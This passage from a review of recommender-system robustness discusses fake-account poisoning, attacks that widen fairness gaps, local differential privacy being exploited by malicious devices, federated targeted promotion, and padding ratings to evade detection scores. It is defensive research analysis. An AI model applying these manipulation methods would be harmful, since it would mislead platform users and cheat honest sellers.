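| MovieLens-1M | Users similar to the victim | 42.0% | 25.6% |

More active users were easier to attack on Yelp and harder to attack on MovieLens. Deldjoo and colleagues think the density of the data explains the difference, since the average user has about five ratings in their Yelp sample and 166 in MovieLens-1M. A Yelp user with one or two ratings gives an attacker little to imitate, while an active MovieLens user and their neighbours have long histories that a few fake accounts can't easily outweigh.

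A defence that blocked these attacks would remove this inequality, but which group gained more would depend on the site's data. The choice of model also matters. With matrix factorisation trained by BPR, the success rates for the two groups were within about 12% of each other in all four cases.

### Attacks that aim at fairness

An attacker may also want to make the recommender less fair. Wang and Ge suggest that a rival company could do this to damage a platform's reputation or cause it legal trouble. In their experiments, each fake account had a stated gender as well as a list of clicks, and the attacker didn't know which model the site used. They added 60 fake accounts to Last.fm, equal to about 10% of its users, and 180 to MovieLens-1M, equal to about 3%.

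The table shows NDCG@50, in percent, for LightGCN with and without the penalty on the difference between men's and women's losses.

| Data | Training | Men, before | Women, before | Gap, before | Men, attacked | Women, attacked | Gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm | Ordinary | 26.01 | 23.86 | 2.15 | 23.29 | 19.27 | 4.02 |
| Last.fm | Fairness penalty | 23.74 | 23.87 | 0.13 | 21.08 | 17.67 | 3.41 |
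| MovieLens-1M | Ordinary | 6.06 | 5.87 | 0.19 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 0.27 |
| MovieLens-1M | Fairness penalty | 6.17 | 6.08 | 0.09 | 6.09 | 5.95 | 0.14 |

The fairness penalty gave only partial protection on Last.fm. After the attack, the gap was 3.41 points with the penalty and 4.02 without it, but women got worse recommendations with the penalty (17.67) than without it (19.27).

Such a penalty is vulnerable to fake accounts because it relies on the gender each account states. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 for men and 0.6 for 220 real women, so the penalty acts on a difference of 0.1. If 60 fake accounts claim to be women and have an average loss of 0.2, the average for "women" falls to 0.51 and the difference nearly disappears. The real women's average loss is still 0.6, but the penalty now does almost nothing to reduce it. Calculating the penalty only on accounts the site has verified would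 prevent this.

The MovieLens results are less convincing, because the gaps are small and Wang and Ge report single scores with no measure of variation. With NCF, a neural version of matrix factorisation, the gap doubled from 0.09 to 0.18 points under attack, but scores rose for both men and women. Wang and Ge also report that their attack widened the NDCG gap by an average of 1,260% in models with the fairness penalty. That average comes mostly from the two Last.fm models, whose gaps started at 0.05 and 0.13 points, so a modest increase in points produced a very large percentage.

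Boratto and colleagues tested fairness to users and to sellers by adding or deleting links in the input records of three graph-based recommenders. They chose the changes that would most widen the gap between groups, and they did not retrain the models. Fairness to users was more fragile. A limited number of changes widened the gap in recommendation quality between groups of users. The gap in exposure between groups of sellers grew less because it was already wide.

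Their attacker can see and edit the site's data directly, so the results measure how sensitive the models are, not what fake accounts could achieve.

Few defences aim for both robustness and fairness. In January 2024, Boratto and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper on recommenders that dealt with both, and it addressed differences between training and test data rather than attacks. PAD combines protection against misclicks with protection for niche items, and Wang and Ge tested a fairness penalty under attack. Neither study measured whether the defence also stopped an attacker from promoting an item.

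### Checks to run before deployment

A site can test a defence for unfairness by training the recommender with and without it and comparing three sets of figures.

To check quality by user group, the site can divide its test users by number of interactions and by the share of niche items in their histories. It can also divide them by gender or age if it has that information and is allowed to use it this way. Each group's score matters more than the gap between groups, since the gap can close when the better-served group gets worse recommendations. Training each version several times shows whether a difference is larger than chance variation. The 0.08-point change on MovieLens under Wang and Ge's attack might be within that variation.

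Comparing exposure by item popularity requires a fixed measure of merit, taken from the data before any filtering. In the example of 1,000 clicks, niche items had 20% of the clicks before the filter and 15.6% after it. If they got 15% of the places, their exposure ratio would be 0.75 against the original data but 0.96 against the filtered data, so using the filtered data would hide most of the damage.

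The site should consider the exposure ratio together with the results of its promotion attacks, because a recommender that showed everyone the same best-sellers would keep every obscure target out of the lists and get a perfect Robustness Improvement score. Conversely, the contrastive models gave obscure items more exposure but made them easier to promote.

To measure false alarms by account type, the site needs accounts it knows are genuine, such as customers with verified payments. It can then run the detector separately on new, very active and unusual customers and count the flags in each group. With 1,000 accounts of each type, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten flags, give or take three. A sample of that size is large enough to notice a group with a rate of 5%, but not one with a rate of 1.5%.

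If the detector too often flags very active customers or those with unusual tastes, the site can raise the threshold for those groups or have a person review their accounts. Raising the threshold for new customers would be riskier, because most fake accounts are also new. The site can instead look for further evidence, such as a payment record, before it reduces the weight of a new customer's data.

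## Effects on privacy and interpretability

Checking a new customer's payment record can keep a site from wrongly flagging her as suspicious, but the site has to know more about her. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe privacy and interpretability as positively correlated with robustness, based on earlier papers rather than their own experiments.

### Differential privacy as a limit on fake accounts

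A trained recommender can reveal personal information about its users. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) describes an attack that predicts users' ages from the numbers that represent them in the model. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding randomness to training, so that any result would be almost as likely if one person's data were missing.

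The user-level definition compares a table D with D′, the same table without one user's row. Training is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

probability that D gives a result in S ≤ e^ε × probability that D′ gives a result in S

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε is the privacy parameter, not the size of a disturbance as in adversarial training, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

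Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because the row whose influence it bounds could belong to a fake account. With ε at 0.1, e^ε is 1.105. If a book has a 5% chance of entering Alice's top ten without Eve's fake account, it has at most a 5.5% chance with it, whatever Eve clicks. With k fake accounts, Eve can multiply the chance by at most e^(kε). Twenty accounts could multiply it by up to 7.4, raising it from 5% to 37%.

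The table shows the highest chance an attacker could give an outcome that would otherwise have a 5% chance. Where multiplying 5% by the factor would give more than 100%, the table uses the corresponding limit on the chance that the outcome doesn't happen.

| Fake accounts | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 95% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 37% | 100% |
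| 30 | 6.7% | 95% | 100% |

This bound covers promotion attacks directly, unlike PORE's certificate, because it applies to any outcome, including a target item entering a user's list. It also requires no clean table, because it compares the data including the fake accounts to the same data without them.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves that differential privacy limits what an attacker can achieve by changing training records. The attacker tries to minimize a loss, such as the distance between the trained model and the one she wants. If she changes k records, the expected loss can't fall below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data, where ε is the privacy parameter. With ε at 0.1, she would have to change at least 24 records to cut the expected loss to a tenth. The bound holds even if she knows all the data and the training method, as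 long as she doesn't know the random numbers drawn during training.

Most practical systems use a looser definition of differential privacy, which allows a small extra probability δ. This weakens the protection against poisoned data, and Ma and colleagues show that an attacker might even achieve her goal completely. In their experiments on classification and regression models, attacks succeeded once the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Either differential privacy protects better than has been proved, or stronger attacks exist.

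Differential privacy's bound on the influence of fake accounts weakens quickly at the attack sizes researchers usually test. On MovieLens-1M, fake accounts equal to 1% of users would number 60, and with ε at 0.1 they could multiply the probability of a given output by up to 403. *IndirectAD* would use 500 accounts on a site with a million users, and keeping the factor at 7.4 against that attack would require an ε of 0.004.

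### Protecting an account instead of a click

These figures assume that ε applies to a whole account, but some private recommenders protect only one rating at a time. If each rating has an ε of 0.1 and a fake account has 15 ratings, the account has an ε of 1.5, and even two such accounts could multiply a probability by about 20.

Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, built a matrix factorisation method, DPALS, that protects whole accounts:

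1. It calculates each user's embedding from her own ratings and the current item embeddings, without noise.
2. It shortens any user embedding that exceeds a set length, limits the size of each rating, and counts only a fixed number of each user's ratings, chosen at random.
3. It adds noise to the sums from which it calculates the item embeddings, then repeats the process for a few rounds.

A user's own recommendations can make full use of her data, but her data affect other people's recommendations only through the noisy item embeddings. This rule, called joint differential privacy, comes from earlier work and is meant to keep users' ratings secret. It also suits defense against fake accounts, because they do harm only by changing other people's recommendations. The limits in the second step help as well. If the method counts 50 ratings per user and a fake profile has 100, it counts the rating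 of the target item only half the time.

On MovieLens-10M, DPALS matched the error of the best earlier private method using 23% of the users. With all the users, its error was at least 7% lower than that method's. Chien and colleagues report that, with moderate privacy, it remained competitive with the non-private version at recommending films from a larger MovieLens dataset.

With more users, a site can protect privacy with less loss of accuracy, because the same noise matters less when more people contribute to each item. According to Chien and colleagues' theory, a site with 100 times as many users could use an ε about 100 times smaller with the same error. The smaller ε would protect each user better, but it wouldn't help against an attacker who always controls 1% of accounts, because her number of accounts, k, would be 100 times larger and k × ε would stay the same.

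### What privacy costs in accuracy

Parsarad and Wagner tested two kinds of differential privacy on four recommenders, using MovieLens-1M and Yelp data. During training, DPSGD caps the length of each example's gradient, averages the gradients in a batch and adds noise before updating the model. Local differential privacy randomises each user's data before the site receives it.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the recommender. NCF, the neural version of matrix factorisation, lost less than 10% of its NDCG@10 under differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD) with ε near 1. Two kinds of matrix factorisation, one trained with BPR, lost more, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses each user's history and reconstructs it, lost the most. Training also took longer. On MovieLens, the BPR model stopped after 48 epochs without DPSGD but ran for all 400 with it.

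Users who mostly chose unpopular items had the lowest NDCG in every model, and relaxing the privacy setting mainly improved the ranking of popular items. Strong DPSGD noise sometimes gave unpopular items a larger share of recommendations, but Parsarad and Wagner attribute this to the model becoming less able to tell popular items from unpopular ones. A site could mistake that loss of accuracy for greater fairness to sellers.

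The 10% figure doesn't cover protection against fake accounts, because DPSGD sets its noise per training example, which for most of these models appears to be a single interaction. The average MovieLens user in the experiments had 138 ratings, so an ε of 1 per interaction guarantees almost nothing about a whole account. Published tests of fake accounts against a differentially private recommender are hard to find, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

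### Private data that an attacker can falsify

Local differential privacy can make poisoning easier. In the scheme that Parsarad and Wagner describe, with ε at 1, a device reports an item its user clicked with probability 73% and an item its user did not click with probability 27%. To estimate from these reports how many people like a book, a site must subtract the 27% expected by chance and divide the result by the difference between 73% and 27%.

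When devices randomly flip some of their click reports to protect privacy, the site corrects the totals for the flips. An attacker's device can skip the random step and always report a click. At ε = 1, each false report counts as about 1.6 people after the correction. At ε = 0.1, an honest device reports the truth only 52.5% of the time, and each false report counts as 10.5 people. Stronger privacy therefore gives each attacker more influence under this scheme, whereas noise that the site adds during training reduces it. Researchers have designed attacks on such schemes, for example in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025).

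Protecting privacy can also make manipulation harder to detect. *Privacy-preserving and yet Robust Collaborative Filtering Recommender as a Service* (2019) describes privacy and robustness as complementary but also in conflict. They are complementary because leaked data help attackers imitate real customers, and because attackers also use fake accounts to extract private information from recommendations. They conflict because detection works poorly when users' inputs are hidden. For example, RDMA needs each account's ratings, GraphRfi uses rating dates and review statistics, and LoRec uses the titles in a customer's history.

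Parsarad and Wagner cite work showing that shortening users' histories to protect privacy can make a recommender easier to poison.

### Federated recommenders and Spattack

A federated recommender keeps each user's clicks and embedding on her own device. The device calculates how the shared item embeddings should change and sends only those changes to the server, which combines them with other users' changes. The server therefore has no click histories to check for signs of fraud. A malicious device doesn't have to invent clicks, because it can send arbitrary changes directly.

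In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that promote items to one group of users, such as older people who buy medicines, while mostly leaving other users' lists alone. They defined the group as everyone who had interacted with a chosen set of items. The table shows the share of each group with the promoted item in their top five recommendations.

| Data | Malicious devices | Target group | Other users |
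|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.2%, about 2 | 100% | 6.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1%, about 6 | 100% | 3.8% |
| Steam (video games) | 0.2%, about 8 | 100% | 6.3% |

Recommendation quality hardly changed, so monitoring average accuracy on the server would have revealed little. However, the target groups were probably small. Most of the percentages that Yan and colleagues report for target users on Steam are multiples of 1/61, and many of those on MovieLens-100K are multiples of 1/7, which suggests groups of about 61 and 7 people respectively.

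They also tested seven existing defences, and most left the attack largely effective. Taking the median of the devices' changes instead of the average worked best on the film data, but it stopped working once about 1% of devices were malicious, and it made recommendations noticeably worse. If 1,000 devices take part and only ten send a change for an obscure film, three of them malicious, the median of the 1,000 values is zero. The attack fails, but the seven genuine viewers have no influence either. Bulyan, which discards unusual updates before combining the rest, sometimes made the attack stronger. Yan and colleagues explain that such filtering weakens the few genuine updates an item receives, so the malicious ones dominate.

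Five of the seven defences compare individual devices' updates. These updates can reveal what a user clicked, so some federated systems encrypt them and let the server see only their sum. This hides malicious updates along with genuine ones, so the server cannot make the comparisons these defences need.

Zhang and colleagues point out that federated users often add noise to their updates, much as adversarial training disturbs embeddings. The resemblance is weak because privacy noise is random, and random shifts did far less damage than adversarial ones in He and colleagues' experiment on embeddings. A malicious device can also leave the noise out. The survey's claim about privacy therefore holds when the site itself adds noise at the level of whole accounts and only a few accounts are fake, but not for privacy methods that stop the site from seeing what each user sends.

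### Explanations as a way to find attacks

Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a model made a prediction. Zhang and colleagues argue that it improves robustness because staff who trace the reasoning behind a bad recommendation can find the false data that caused it. They give the example of a recommender built on explicit logical rules, but they describe no experiment in which explanations exposed an attack. Such experiments on recommenders are hard to find.

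Explanations could plausibly help expose manipulation in simple models. In the bookshop example, staff could check why the system recommends Item6 to Alice and see that the prediction is based on Eve's accounts, whose ratings are identical. They would have to keep this explanation internal, since showing Alice other people's ratings would breach those people's privacy.

An accurate explanation can also make a manipulated recommendation look reasonable. After Eve's segment attack, an item-based system would explain the recommendation of her book with "because you liked Harry Potter". That correctly describes the model's calculation, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

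Matrix factorisation is harder to explain because its embedding entries have no assigned meaning. Developers often use separate tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. These estimates can change with the data, so an attack may affect the explanation as well as the recommendation.

### A small test of explanations under attack

Alohali (2026), in *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability in E-Commerce Recommender Systems*, tested this on Amazon electronics reviews with three models:

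- TF-IDF, which compares the words in product reviews with the words in reviews of products the user liked.
- SVD, a form of matrix factorisation.
- NeuMF, the neural recommender from the earlier denoising tests.

For TF-IDF, Alohali replaced words in the text of 50 recommended products with synonyms until the products no longer scored as a good match. He then used Jaccard overlap to compare the keywords in LIME's explanations before and after the change. For the other two models, he added 20 fake accounts to 9,716 real users. Each fake account gave the target product five stars and 49 popular products one star.

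| Attack | Effect on recommendations | Overlap of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen synonyms, TF-IDF | 76% of products dropped | 0.24 |
| Random synonyms, TF-IDF | 52% of products dropped | 0.28 |
| Fake accounts, SVD | Users with a predicted rating of at least 4 rose from 544 to 801 in 1,000 | Not measured |
| Fake accounts, NeuMF | Users with the target in their top ten rose from 7 to 17 in 1,000 | Described for one recommendation |

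Alohali concludes from these results that attacks damage recommendations and explanations together. He also proposes a "Recommender's Trilemma", in which a system can't maximise accuracy, robustness and explainability at the same time.

The experiment supports a much weaker claim, because random synonyms changed the explanations almost as much as chosen ones did. If LIME lists ten keywords, an overlap of 0.24 or 0.28 means that about four remained in either case. Some change is unavoidable, because LIME can't list a word that the attacker has removed. Alohali compares these figures with an overlap of 0.85 to 0.92 for unaltered text, but he took that range from earlier studies instead of measuring it on his own model.

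The evidence from NeuMF is weaker still. Only ten more users in 1,000 saw the target, and the study doesn't show how much retraining alone would change the count. In the text, Alohali attributes the change in the model's reasoning to the product's identifier, but the chart's caption names brand, design and price.

Alohali presents the trilemma as a conjecture. The formula caps the sum of the three scores, but that alone doesn't prove a trade-off, because the sum of any three capped scores is also capped. His results also fit the conjecture poorly, since NeuMF was far more accurate than TF-IDF and its explanations were more stable under attack.

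He suggests using sudden changes in explanations as an alarm, but he didn't test this. Judging by the TF-IDF figures, such an alarm would have trouble distinguishing an attack from an honest seller's rewrite of a product description. The survey's claim about interpretability remains a reasonable hypothesis for models whose reasoning staff can follow, but there is no good evidence for it in other models.

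### Giving a reason to the people a defence affects

A site may also have to explain its decision to a customer or seller it has penalised. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires hosting services, including marketplaces, to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a user because the user's content is illegal or breaks their terms. This covers suspending an account, removing a review, and demoting a product in the recommendations. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, whether the service used automated means, and how the user can challenge it. The Act exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, an exemption that may cover some networks of fake accounts.

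Larger platforms must also offer a complaints system in which people, not only software, decide the outcome. Their terms and conditions must describe the main factors behind their recommendations.

It is less clear how far these duties apply to training. A platform that deletes a seller's account as fake plainly has to give a reason. Giving a customer's clicks a weight of 0.05 in the loss may make her recommendations worse, but it doesn't suspend her account or hide anything she posted, so the duty probably doesn't apply. SIM's penalty on suspicious items lowers their rank, which looks more like demotion.

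The methods differ in how well they can explain to a customer why her ratings were treated as suspicious. RDMA gives a reason she can check, such as "you gave top marks to five products that almost nobody else has rated", although that would also describe a genuine fan of obscure films. GraphRfi's decision trees partly use embedding entries that would mean nothing to her. LoRec can report only that it rated her as more suspicious than average at most of its checks. SemanticShield's language model could write a fluent reason, but it may not be the one that determined the model's answer.

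A precise reason also helps an attacker. If a site told Eve that her account had too high an RDMA, she could add filler ratings until the score fell. The site can avoid this by stating the facts it relied on, such as five accounts opened on the same day with identical ratings, and withholding the formula and the threshold. A reviewer who confirms those facts before the site acts can also write the explanation and catch some false alarms.
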